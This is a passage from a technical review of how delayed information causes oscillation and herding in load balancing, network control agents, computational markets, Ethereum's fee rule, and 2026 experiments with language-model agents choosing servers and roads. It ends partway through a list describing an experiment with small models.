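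In the simulations, this method lost fewer packets than random choice or joining the shortest queue. It performed about as well as choosing at random among the few best ports, which needs a more complex chip because it sorts all the ports. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that their circuit would occupy 12 percent of the area.

### Rejecting requests at random

These policies all change how jobs choose, but Klein and colleagues prefer to have each resource reject new requests with a probability proportional to its current load. A rejected consumer then tries the other resource. During an oscillation, the busier resource rejects more requests, which diverts consumers to the less busy one.

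The simulations had 20 consumers and two resources, in two scenarios. In the first, modeled on supermarket checkouts, tasks wait in line and each takes 20 units of time. Messages also take 20 units, and consumers pause for about 40 units between tasks. The table shows the average completion time and its standard deviation, with the share of requests rejected in brackets.

| Age of information | No rejection | Rejection always on | Rejection only during oscillations |
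|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 ± 4 | 160 ± 6 (33%) | 160 ± 4 (0%) |
| 50 | 160 ± 7 | 160 ± 6 (34%) | 160 ± 6 (29%) |
| 100 | 167 ± 8 | 161 ± 6 (35%) | 161 ± 6 (33%) |

The shortest possible average wait is about 160 units. If both resources work continuously, together they complete one task every 10 units, so each of the 20 consumers gets a result every 200 units, which includes 160 units of waiting and a pause of 40. An average of 167 means that about 3 percent of capacity was idle. Rejection recovers most of this loss, but about a third of requests have to be sent again.

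The second scenario resembles a movie theater, where later arrivals get worse seats. Each resource has 15 places worth 15, 14, 13 and so on, and a task takes 160 units of time. The loss from delay is larger than in the first scenario. Without rejection, average quality falls from 9.6 with current information to 9.1 at a delay of 50 and 7.6 at a delay of 100. With rejection, it is 9.7, 9.8 and 9.6 in the same three cases.

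Average quality overstates the benefit of rejection, because consumers complete fewer tasks when resources can reject requests. At a delay of 100, they complete 300 tasks with rejection and 331 without. Multiplying tasks by average quality gives a total of about 2,880 with rejection and 2,520 without, so rejection still clearly helps. But at a delay of 50, the total is about 2,970 with rejection and 3,020 without. With current information, rejection lowers the total by about 8 percent. In this scenario, resources reject between 59 and 66 percent of requests.

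To avoid rejecting requests when there is no oscillation, Klein and colleagues had each resource monitor its own load. Every 20 time units, the resource records its load and runs a Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into regular waves, on the last 30 values. It starts rejecting requests if any wave is strong enough. With current information, this cut rejections to zero in the checkout scenario and to 6 percent in the theater scenario. In the theater scenario with a delay of 100, average quality was 9.3, slightly lower than with constant rejection.

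A regular rise and fall in total demand could also trigger the test. The resources therefore compare their loads, which rise and fall together if demand is changing but move in opposite directions if delay is the cause. This check worked with two resources but may be harder with many, because customers who leave one resource spread over all the others, so no two loads move clearly in opposite directions.

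### Two agents with opposed goals

Herding requires agents that respond alike, whereas *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) considers two agents that adjust the same mobile network with opposed goals. The network divides its radio capacity into 51 blocks. One agent protects users who need short delays, giving them two more blocks whenever their delay exceeds 18 milliseconds. The other saves energy, lowering the cap on total capacity by two blocks whenever less than 72 percent of the permitted capacity is in use.

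A larger quota can create spare capacity, which prompts the energy agent to lower the cap. The lower cap increases delay, so the first agent raises the quota again, without either agent knowing that the other exists.

The loop gain measures how strongly the agents provoke each other. If lowering the cap by one block leads the first agent to want *a* more blocks, and each of these leads the second to lower the cap by *b* blocks, the gain is *ab*. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the agents fall into a limit cycle if the gain is above 1 and their observations are at least one action interval old. An agent repeats its step until it sees the effect, so the swings should be at least as large as

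step size × (delay / action interval, rounded up).

With steps of 2 blocks, a delay of about 7 seconds and an action every 5 seconds, this gives at least 4 blocks.

Their proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. They argue that the agents cannot stay near the point where their goals balance, and that limits on the quota and the cap keep the agents within bounds. This does not rule out the agents settling elsewhere, for example with the cap at one of its limits.

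The proposed remedy is an arbiter that must approve every change. It accepts a change only if the quotas still fit under the cap, protected users keep a minimum quota, the setting has not changed in the last 8 seconds, and the change is at least one block. When proposals conflict, it gives the highest priority to protecting the delay target and the lowest to saving energy. The 8-second wait is longer than the reporting delay, so agents see the effect of one change before they can make another to the same setting. In terms of the Huberman–Hogg model, the arbiter limits the revision rate to suit the age of the information.

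Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested this on working 5G software with a simulated radio link and two user devices. Each run lasted six minutes and included two surges in traffic. They made five runs in each of four setups: no agents, the delay agent alone, both agents, and both agents with the arbiter. After the first 40 seconds, the cap moved over a range of 8.4 blocks on average with both agents, and 0.4 blocks when the arbiter was added.

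The arbiter clearly kept the settings steady, but the test is weak evidence for the limit cycle. The cap never moved when the delay agent ran alone, but that agent doesn't control the cap. The energy agent never ran alone, and it might have moved the cap in response to the surges even without the delay agent. From the second surge onward, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs with both agents, so only one run reached the predicted minimum of 4.

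The arbiter's effect on users was mixed. With both agents and no arbiter, the other users' data rate was too low 40 percent of the time, and the arbiter reduced this to 0.3 percent. But the rate was too low 55 percent of the time with the delay agent alone and 0.6 percent with no agents, so conflict between the agents was not the main cause. The protected users missed their delay target 93 percent of the time with the arbiter, 85 percent with both agents and no arbiter, and 83 percent with no agents. These misses were partly due to the simulated radio link, which was slow and erratic.

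Of the 548 changes that the arbiter rejected, 537 broke the capacity rules and only 11 came too soon after another change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the waiting time, which is the part of the remedy that deals with delay. Both agents also followed simple fixed rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expect the arbiter to work equally well with agents that learn or use a language model, but have not tested this.

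### Who can apply each remedy

The remedies differ in whose cooperation they require.

| Remedy | Who must change | What they need to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | Agents, or whoever sends them reports | Two queue lengths per job | Can overload slow servers |
| Small preference for the shortest queue | A dispatcher, or enough of the agents | Which queue is shortest, server speeds, rough delay | Wastes some of the value of fresh reports |
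| Correcting for age | Agents | All queue lengths, arrival rate, age of reports | Can fail if the estimates are wrong |
| Reports of random age | Whoever sends the reports | Nothing extra | Some agents get very old reports |
| Random rejection | Resources | Their own load, and each other's to recognize changes in demand | Repeated requests, and sometimes fewer completed tasks |
| Arbitration | Whoever controls access to the shared settings | Effect of each change, total delay | Slower response, and dependence on one component |

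A company that runs its own cluster can use any of these methods, and with a single dispatcher, counting the jobs already sent is hard to beat. When agents have many owners, nobody can make them choose at random or correct for the age of reports, although rewards may encourage them to do so.

An operator can partly make up for not controlling agents by controlling the reports they see. Mitzenmacher's selfish jobs gained by reading the whole board. If the operator showed each job only two randomly chosen queues, a job that always joins the shorter queue it can see would follow the two-choice policy. This works only while agents cannot pool their reports or measure the queues themselves.

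Controlling the resources requires nothing from the agents, but the resources' owners need a reason to do it. A company can tell its own servers to reject requests, but an independent provider that rejects them may lose the customer to a competitor and would probably prefer to raise its price when busy.

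## Prices in computational markets

A provider that raises its price when busy reduces demand without rejecting any requests. Whether this stabilizes the system depends on how the price is set and how old it is when people or programs act on it. Acting on old prices can cause growing swings, as in the cobweb model.

### Auctions for idle workstations

In Spawn, the owners of idle workstations sold processor time in slices, which lasted 60 seconds in the main experiments. While one slice ran, programs bid for the next. Waldspurger and colleagues used sealed-bid second-price auctions, in which bidders cannot see each other's bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. This encourages programs to bid what a slice is worth to them. A slice with only one bidder was free.

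Each application received a steady income and divided it among its subtasks. In the simplest experiment, a subtask bid on the machine that would become free first and, if it lost, bid on another. The table shows the results for three applications with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1.

| Network | Income of all applications, per second | Income per machine | Average price per second | Standard deviation |
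|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0100 | $0.0098 | $0.0013 |
| 12 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0050 | $0.0049 | $0.0007 |
| 64 simulated machines | $12 | $0.1875 | $0.1879 | $0.0266 |

In all three networks, the standard deviation of the price was only 13 to 14 percent of the average. This is more informative about stability than the close match between average price and income per machine, which is weak evidence. If programs spend nearly everything they receive, the long-run average price has to be close to income per machine, however much the price fluctuates.

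The price also adapted quickly. With two applications of equal income on six machines, it had settled at $0.0033 per second. A third application then arrived with twice the income of either. It won its first slice 75 seconds later, and the price rose to $0.0067 within a few auction cycles.

Prices were far less steady when a single auction was repeated many times. Waldspurger and colleagues gave three bidders incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per round and had them bid all the money they had. The price averaged $6, the sum of the incomes, but oscillated between $3 and $8. In the first round the richest bidder wins and pays $2, which leaves it with $1. The losers keep their money and bid more next time, so the price climbs until a winner has to spend most of its savings, and then the price drops. The oscillation comes from unspent money, not old information, and the rule for breaking ties also affected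 its size. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested replacing the auction with a rule that gives each program processor time in proportion to its income, which keeps the price steady.

They had also warned that computational ecosystems might oscillate widely or become chaotic, but the average price in the Spawn network did neither. They did not test why, so the following explanation is an inference from the system's design.

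Budgets probably did the most to stabilize Spawn's market. If the price halves, a program with a fixed income can afford at most twice as many time slices, so its demand responds in proportion. In the Huberman–Hogg model, by contrast, a slight advantage can attract almost every agent that reconsiders. Spawn's bids were also fairly recent, because a machine accepted the best offer only when its current slice was about to end. Programs that lost could immediately bid elsewhere. In the larger networks, applications used prices to decide which subtasks to fund, but each machine was linked to only four others, so a cheap machine could not attract bids from the whole network.

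The Spawn experiments might have missed some oscillations. They ran only three applications, and the figures for six machines cover 800 seconds, or about 13 slices, which is too short to detect a slow cycle. Averaging prices across machines can also hide swings in opposite directions, and prices on individual machines were poorly balanced at any given moment. In the 64-machine simulation, the machines' total revenues still differed by about 25 percent after 50 slices. The experiments therefore show that a small computational market can keep a steady average price, but not that a large one with many independent buyers would.

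### Producing for yesterday's price

An auction cannot prevent cycles if agents decide what to produce before they know its price. In *A Computational Market Model Based on Individual Action*, Steiglitz, Honig and Cohen simulated 1,000 agents that each eat one unit of food a day and produce either food or gold. An agent produces gold if, at yesterday's price, the gold would be worth more than the food it could grow instead. The agents then trade in a sealed-bid auction, where those with too little food bid above yesterday's price and those with too much ask for less.

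In the computational market studied by Steiglitz and colleagues, the price of food swung widely and did not settle. The price rose while stocks were short, which drew more agents into growing food. By the time stocks returned to normal, the price was at its peak and too many agents were growing food, so a glut built up and the price fell. Trading volume was highest at the turning points, where supply and demand matched.

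The swings were smaller when agents used memory or prediction. Speculators, who produced nothing and tried to buy low and sell high, made the price much more stable. Some of them bought when the price was well below a running average and sold when it was well above. They could store food during a glut and sell it during a shortage. Processor time cannot be stored, so speculators in a market like Spawn would have to trade rights to future time instead.

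### Price wars among sellers

Sellers who set their own prices can produce cycles without any delay. Greenwald (1999) simulated such markets in *Learning to Play Network Games*. Five automated sellers offer the same product, which costs them 0.5 and is worth 1 to each of 1,000 buyers. A fifth of the buyers pick a seller at random, two fifths compare two sellers, and two fifths use a shopbot, a program that finds the lowest price.

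The sellers revise their prices at random times. In the basic version, they know the mix of buyers and all current prices, and each picks the price that would earn it the most if the others kept theirs. The cheapest seller attracts 60 percent of buyers and the most expensive 4 percent, so charging slightly less than the cheapest rival is usually profitable.

After more than 200 cuts of 0.002 each, the price reaches about 0.533. At that point, selling to 60 percent of buyers earns no more than selling to 4 percent at a price of 1. The next seller therefore returns to 1 and the others follow. The cheapest seller then raises its price to just below theirs, remaining the cheapest, and the undercutting starts again.

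Greenwald proved that no fixed set of prices is an equilibrium in this market. In the symmetric equilibrium, sellers draw their prices at random from a particular distribution, and each earns 0.02 for every purchase on the market. By Greenwald's formula, each earns about 0.053 on average in the price-war cycle, more than at equilibrium. Unlike thrashing, these cycles waste nothing in the model, because every buyer still gets the product and every seller has the same costs. A price cut only moves money from sellers to buyers.

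Sellers could also set prices without knowing anything about their rivals or the buyers, by moving their price in one direction while profits rose and reversing when profits fell. When all five sellers did this, prices climbed to nearly 1 and each seller earned 0.075, as though they had agreed to keep prices high. But when one seller instead responded to its rivals' current prices, it earned 0.14 while the other four earned between 0.028 and 0.063. An owner would therefore be tempted to switch to undercutting, and if all of them did, the price wars would return.

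Greenwald also tested algorithms that learn which prices have been profitable, in markets with two sellers. With a version of multiplicative weights, prices went through longer and longer cycles. Giving old results less weight shortened the cycles, and with a suitable weighting the long-run mix of prices was close to the equilibrium. Another algorithm ensures that a seller could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of its prices with another. It reached the equilibrium mix, although individual prices continued to vary because sellers choose prices at random in equilibrium.

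Foresight should also weaken price wars. In the basic version, a seller that undercuts a rival assumes it will keep its new customers, but it loses them as soon as a rival responds. A seller that anticipated this would find a price cut less attractive.

Fresher information would not end these cycles, because all the sellers already have current prices. When one seller revised its price five times as often as the others, it earned substantially more and the cycles sped up. Greenwald warned that this could start an arms race of ever faster price revisions, overloading shopbots with requests for rivals' prices. The shape of the cycle helps to distinguish a price war from an oscillation caused by delay. In a price war, prices fall slowly and then jump back up, and the length of the decline depends on the size and frequency of the cuts, not on how old the sellers' information is.

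Shopping agents could make price wars deeper. *Agentic markets* describes AI systems that search for products and buy them for users, and notes that similar systems are emerging in dynamic pricing. If 95 percent of the buyers in Greenwald's model compared all five sellers and the rest chose at random, the price would fall to about 0.505, barely above cost, before it jumped back up.

### A fee that follows the last block

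Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly maintain a record of accounts and run programs. It groups transactions into blocks and measures the computation they need in units called gas. Until August 2021, users bid for space in a block and paid what they bid. Under a reform called EIP-1559, they now pay a base fee for each unit of gas, and usually a small tip to whoever produces the block. The network destroys the base fee, so block producers cannot profit by inflating it.

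Software sets the base fee after every block by comparing the gas that the block used, *g*, with a target, *T*, which is half the maximum:

next base fee = current base fee × [1 + ⅛ × (*g* − *T*)/*T*].

Under EIP 1559, a full block raises the fee by 12.5 percent and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage. The *EIP 1559 FAQ* explains that the design deliberately turns some short-term volatility in fees into volatility in block size.

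This feedback can overshoot. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each block holds 1,000 transactions and has a target of 500. For every block, 3,000 users arrive, and the maximum fees they will pay are spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract exactly 500 of them, but the block is full at any fee up to 220 and empty at 230 or more. If the fee is 218, the full block raises it to about 245, which is more than any user will pay. The empty block that follows lowers it to about 215, and the next block is full again. The fee keeps overshooting because each step is about 30, while the range between full and empty is only 10.

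For small deviations, the condition for stability is easy to calculate. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the fee reduces block use by *e* percent near the fee at which blocks meet the target. A deviation *y* from that fee then becomes

*y*(1 − *e*/8)

after the next block, so the fee settles only if *e* is below 16. In the example, *e* is 45.

Leonardos and colleagues proved that the fee always converges if the step is small enough relative to the spread of users' valuations. By their formula, a step of one eighth is small enough if there are just enough users to fill a block and their valuations are spread evenly over a range at least 14 percent as wide as the median valuation. Heavier demand makes instability more likely because it narrows the range of fees over which a block goes from full to empty.

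They also proved that for any step size, some distribution of valuations leads to Li–Yorke chaos. The proof constructs a path on which the fee rises twice and then falls back to its starting point or below. A theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke guarantees chaos when such a path exists. With steps of one eighth, a full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee 1.6 percent lower, so a block just above the target can raise the fee slightly in between without leaving it higher than it started. If users' valuations are close enough together, that small rise prices all of them out and makes the next block empty. The result shows that chaotic paths are possible, but not how often real demand would produce them.

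Even in the chaotic case, the fee ends up within 12.5 percent of the level that would balance supply and demand. Users may therefore see a fairly steady fee while blocks alternate between full and empty.

The proofs assume that users who miss a block leave. In practice, many of their transactions wait in a pool, which can make the swings worse. Leonardos and colleagues simulated 720 runs of 600 blocks each. Violent swings in block size almost never occurred if the pool dropped every transaction whose maximum fee had fallen below the base fee. The swings became much more common if the pool kept transactions whose maximum fee was up to a third below the base fee, because many waiting transactions could then become eligible at once.

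### What happened on Ethereum

Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) examined the first weeks of data after the reform in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*. During 450 blocks of fairly steady demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of Ethereum's currency unit), but block sizes swung between empty and full. Over the whole period, 24 percent of blocks were more than 95 percent full. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) also found volatile block use.

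The same step was too small for sudden surges. During what appears to have been a sale of digital collectibles, the average price users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee would need about 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes at the time, to rise that much.

Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore proposed a step that grows when recent blocks are far from the target on average and shrinks when they are close to it. They compared this with fixed steps in simulations of the steady period.

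| Step | Share of blocks more than 95 percent full |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 26% |
| One eighth | 21% |
| One sixteenth | 15% |
| Variable | 6% |

The variable step fell to about a tenth of its usual size in this period. Since demand was equally random in every simulation, the differences suggest that most of the nearly full blocks occurred because the base fee overreacted. The real data are harder to interpret because blocks arrived at random intervals at the time, and a block that follows a long gap has more transactions to include, regardless of the fee.

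In September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which produces blocks at fixed 12-second intervals. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) compares average block sizes before and after the switch. It also proves that the long-run average lies between the target and about 6.3 percent above it, even under chaos. The average can exceed the target because a full block and an empty one together lower the fee slightly. If every block were either full or empty, the fee would stay level over time only with about 53 full blocks for every 47 empty ones.

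The actual average was 2.9 percent above the target before the switch and 2.0 percent above it afterwards. These small excesses imply large swings, because under the update rule the excess is approximately one sixteenth of the mean squared deviation from the target, measured as a fraction of the target. A typical block was therefore about 68 percent above or below the target before the switch and 57 percent afterwards. Regular intervals seem to have reduced the swings without ending them. The averages cannot show how much of the remaining variation was chaos and how much was random demand.

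### Changes through 2026

Ethereum still adjusts the base fee by up to one eighth per block, according to *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026). But it has added a separate fee for "blobs", large batches of data posted mainly by rollups. Rollups are networks that process transactions elsewhere and record them on Ethereum. The blob fee rises exponentially with the excess over the target that has built up over past blocks.

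This fee has had little opportunity to regulate demand. *Do Rollups Self-Organize?* (2026) estimates that the largest rollups in its sample together post about 1.3 blobs per block, well below a target of three, so the fee stays at its minimum. A steady price in these conditions does not show whether the rule would be stable under heavy demand. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026) cites two later changes that increased blob capacity and linked the blob fee to the cost of ordinary computation.

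The same study of rollups fitted a simple statistical model to past fees. In the fitted model, a deviation in the ordinary base fee takes about 324 blocks, or just over an hour, to shrink by half. The fee therefore seems to follow slow changes in demand, which is compatible with large swings in the size of individual blocks.

Other networks have begun to treat short surges and sustained overuse separately. Berger and colleagues describe a rule with two targets on Robinhood Chain, which has a similar fee. With settings close to those in recent use, the targets are 60 million and 10 million units of gas per second, and each determines its own part of the fee. Usage at twice the higher target multiplies that target's part by about 2.7 in 12 seconds, while usage at twice the lower target takes a day to produce the same increase in its part. The fast response keeps computers from falling behind,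 and the slow one limits the growth of stored data without making prices jump from block to block.

Ethereum also plans to meter the growth of its stored data separately, and *More Meters or More Prices?* (2026) compares fee systems that use one price with those that use several. Berger and colleagues calculate how to set the targets and steps so that sustained overuse would be prohibitively expensive. Their guarantee holds for any pattern of demand, but it limits only total use over a period, so use could still oscillate within that period.

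### When a fresher price would help

More up-to-date prices would help most in the food market, where agents could choose what to produce after seeing what it would sell for. They would help little in Spawn's single auction, where savings cause the oscillation, and would not help sellers in a price war.

On Ethereum, shorter intervals between blocks would make the fee reflect more recent demand but would not make it more stable. As in the two-route game, the delay always equals the interval between adjustments. If blocks came twice as often and held half as much, each would attract half as many users and have half the target, so *e* would not change. The fee would overshoot by the same percentage, twice as often. To stabilize it, the designers would have to make each step smaller, which would slow the fee's response when demand really surges.

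## Experiments with language-model agents

In the earlier simulations and computational markets, a designer wrote the rule for how agents react to an old report or price. An agent built on a large language model reads the report as text and answers with a choice, so researchers can find out how strongly it reacts only by running an experiment. In most of the 2026 experiments, copies of one model crowded onto the same resource, but few of these experiments included a delay long enough to test the older theory.

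### Two servers and a late capacity report

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent with an unfinished job could send it to server A or server B, or wait. If requests exceeded a server's capacity, it accepted a random selection up to that capacity and rejected the rest. All agents read the same two-round-old report of the servers' capacities. Some groups also saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round.

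In a control experiment without an outage, A could always complete six jobs per round and B could complete two. The agents were copies of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, running without extended reasoning. When the agents could see the request counts, all 12 groups behaved identically. In each group, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that B rejected moved back to A. In the second round, B therefore had five times as many requests as it could handle, while A was idle.

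Every job finished in time, but on average a job finished 1.25 rounds after the first round. The average was 0.83 rounds in groups that did not see the counts, where most rejected agents tried A again. Using both servers fully would have reduced the average to 0.5 rounds. The counts had less effect on copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, which averaged 1.02 rounds with the counts and 0.90 without them.

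The capacities never changed in this control, so the old capacity report was still correct. The agents overreacted instead to request counts from the previous round, which are the newest available when all agents choose at once. The swings stopped only because finished jobs left, so the control cannot show whether the swings would otherwise have lasted.

In the main experiment, server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered to a capacity of six, but the report kept listing it as unavailable until the end. Luna agents that saw the request counts missed 61 percent of their deadlines. A 69-word note explaining that A might recover once and would then stay up cut this to 7 percent. A reminder of similar length that the report described an earlier round cut it only to 52 percent. To use an old report well, the agents needed to know what could have changed since, and knowing only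 that it was old helped them little.

The request counts helped here. If one agent tried A and succeeded, the others learned of it a round later, before the capacity report caught up. In one set of Haiku groups, agents missed 20 percent of deadlines with the counts and 74 percent without them.

### Correct news and an idle server

To isolate the response to good news, Ezaki and colleagues had code make all the choices in the first three rounds. This left nine unfinished jobs for the last round, in which A could complete six and B two. They compared the agents' choices with and without a record that A had completed a job in the previous round. The nine agents in each group received identical prompts.

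If *m* agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2).

Sending seven of the nine jobs to A and two to B completes eight. But when Haiku agents had both the note about recovery and the success record, all nine agents in each of the 24 groups chose A, so A completed six jobs and B none. Choosing A was a poor choice even for a selfish agent, which had a six-in-nine chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B.

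Agents with identical prompts cannot coordinate their choices of server, but they could still do better by choosing at random. If each picks A with 74 percent probability, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average, the highest average that independent, identical agents can achieve. None of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested reached this level after seeing the record. Four, including two that reasoned before answering, sent nearly every job to A. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and completed only 4.9 jobs.

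Shortening the delay did not prevent crowding. When Ezaki and colleagues cut it to one round, the capacity report itself showed that A had recovered. Without the note, all the Haiku agents then chose A, whether or not they saw the success record, and B was idle again. Old information had kept agents away from A, but they crowded because they all learned the same thing. Telling Haiku agents that nine jobs remained did not change their choices either.

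The harm from this crowding depends on the spare capacity. If only six jobs remained, or if the agents had another round, all the agents could choose A without wasting anything. If A recovered to a capacity of only three, sharing the success record reduced the number of jobs Luna agents completed from 4.7 to 3.8.

### Different numbers for different agents

The most effective remedy that left the agents free to choose was to put a different random number in each prompt, without explaining what it was for. To check that the effect came from the numbers being different, not just from having a number, Ezaki and colleagues compared groups in which all nine agents had the same number with groups in which each agent had its own. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the last round.

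| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol, another OpenAI model, sent 160 of 216 requests to A when agents shared a number and 158 when they did not. The overall split was almost the same, and the gain came from each group including both agents that chose A and agents that chose B. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it about two thirds of the time when the number was higher.

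Haiku did not use the numbers unless the prompt explained how. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.5 jobs. When the prompt let the others choose freely, Haiku still improved, but too many Luna agents chose B and the group did worse than without a rule.

In an earlier paper, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, the same team (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examined how models use such numbers. They asked groups of four agents to decide individually whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share taking part and one third. Each prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those software assigns to records and users.

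GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved much as though they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents in a group had the same identifier, 91 percent of Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. The average share taking part was still about right, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

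Different identifiers can also be too similar. One common type begins with its creation time. When the four identifiers were created in the same millisecond, they all fell in the lowest third, and about 95 percent of agents took part. When agents shared an identifier, 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous even though the agents were told to choose randomly and independently.

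Giving agents different role names may not be enough to make them choose differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test in which identical agents had to pick different targets without communicating. Labeling them leader and follower did not help, because the labels did not specify which agent should take which target, and after each collision the agents revised their choices in the same way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), eight openly available models scored below equilibrium in congestion games. Two commercial models scored above equilibrium in most two-player games, but the study did not test them in larger groups.

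### Lasting swings on two roads

The clearest sustained oscillation comes from an experiment without any added delay. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A trip took 20 + 80*x* minutes, where *x* was the share of agents on that road, so the average trip would take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road.

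In the first version, each agent knew only which roads it had taken in the previous five rounds and how long those trips had taken. In one run, 29 agents were on the first road in round 2. In the next round, all 29 left it and two others joined. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every round. This happened in all ten runs, and the average trip took 96 minutes.

The Huberman–Hogg equation helps explain why. When every agent reconsiders in every round, the simultaneous version of the equation is unstable if the feedback gain β is above 1. In the run just described, use of the first road was 8 percentage points above one half, and the share choosing it next was 46 points below one half, which implies a gain of nearly 6 over that step. The result resembles the two-round cycle that fast learners fall into in the two-route game.

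Ezaki and colleagues then added a daily message that was the same for all agents. The table shows how each version affected the average trip and the share of agents that changed roads.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | Agents changing roads each round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| Name of the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 | Not frozen; near an even split |
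| The same name, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 | 7% |

The warning ended the oscillation but kept about 96 percent of the agents on one road. These agents avoided the other road because they expected a crowd there, but none formed. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to round 100, all of them stayed in this state.

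Adding yesterday's travel times to a report that named the less crowded road lengthened the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, and all five runs oscillated. Travel times made the swings larger among simulated agents that used a standard learning rule, the opposite of their effect on GPT-5.4 mini. An operator therefore cannot rely on results from conventional learning algorithms to predict how a language model will respond to a report.

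The freezing also depended on the model. The warning pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same direction, but they did not freeze, and their trips lengthened by only 3 to 5 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini did not freeze when it reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, froze even without the warning.

In an earlier simulation, reported in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days. All of them took the same route on the first day, but traffic soon stabilized because agents expected that switching would only crowd the other route. The design also made agents somewhat reluctant to change routes. This probably helped, since it limits how many agents respond to a small difference between the routes, much as switching costs do.

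### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the road game in 12 groups of 20. Half of the groups saw the previous day's travel times and half saw the warning. The average trip took about 62 minutes in both cases, the same as if all 20 people had chosen their roads by coin toss. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

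The people differed from one another far more than the agents did. Some usually took the road that had been less crowded, others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through both halves of the game. The opposing habits nearly canceled out, so about 51 percent of choices went to the less crowded road. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents chose that road less than a tenth of the time. The experiment is consistent with the idea that opposite reactions to the same report stabilize a population, but it does not prove that varied habits kept the human groups balanced, and the people also had a cash bonus for short trips.

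A further 240 people played in mixed groups, all of which saw the warning. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, most of the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The overall average was 71 minutes, compared with about 96 in a group made up only of agents, so the agents also did better in the mixed groups. Compared with an even split, however, the agents' trips were about 20 minutes longer and the people's about 16 minutes shorter. Drivers who delegated their choice of road to such agents would have had the longer trips.

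### How the wording changes the reaction

The layout of a report can change what a population does. In the two-server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues tested agents that had never tried server A and had just learned that it might recover. About 1 percent tried it when given a compact report. When given a more detailed report of the same capacities, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents did. Most of this effect came from giving each server its own time stamp.

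To study this sensitivity without servers or roads, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. In each of 100 steps, every agent read the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, move back or stay. The agents had no instruction to join the others.

Some groups read a short numerical summary of the positions, and others read a histogram listing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in one place in all 12 runs with the summary and in none with a histogram. When each move was large, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in every run with a histogram and in none with the summary. The detail missing from the summary explains only part of these differences. Changing only the labels of the histogram, or putting the same summary in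 a table, also changed how agents responded to a given set of positions.

These agents had no scarce resource and no delay, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about overload. It does suggest that the feedback gain of a population of language-model agents can vary even when the model stays the same. Reformatting a status page might change the gain, and therefore how much delay the system can tolerate, without any change to the agents, the network or the servers.

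### Seven small models and a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the older work on diversity. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The resource was overloaded if more agents requested it than it could serve. The agents used small, older language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which can run on a phone or in a car.

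Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. identical agents that do not learn
2. identical agents that learn
3. different models that do not learn
4. different models that learn
5. different models that learn and form groups

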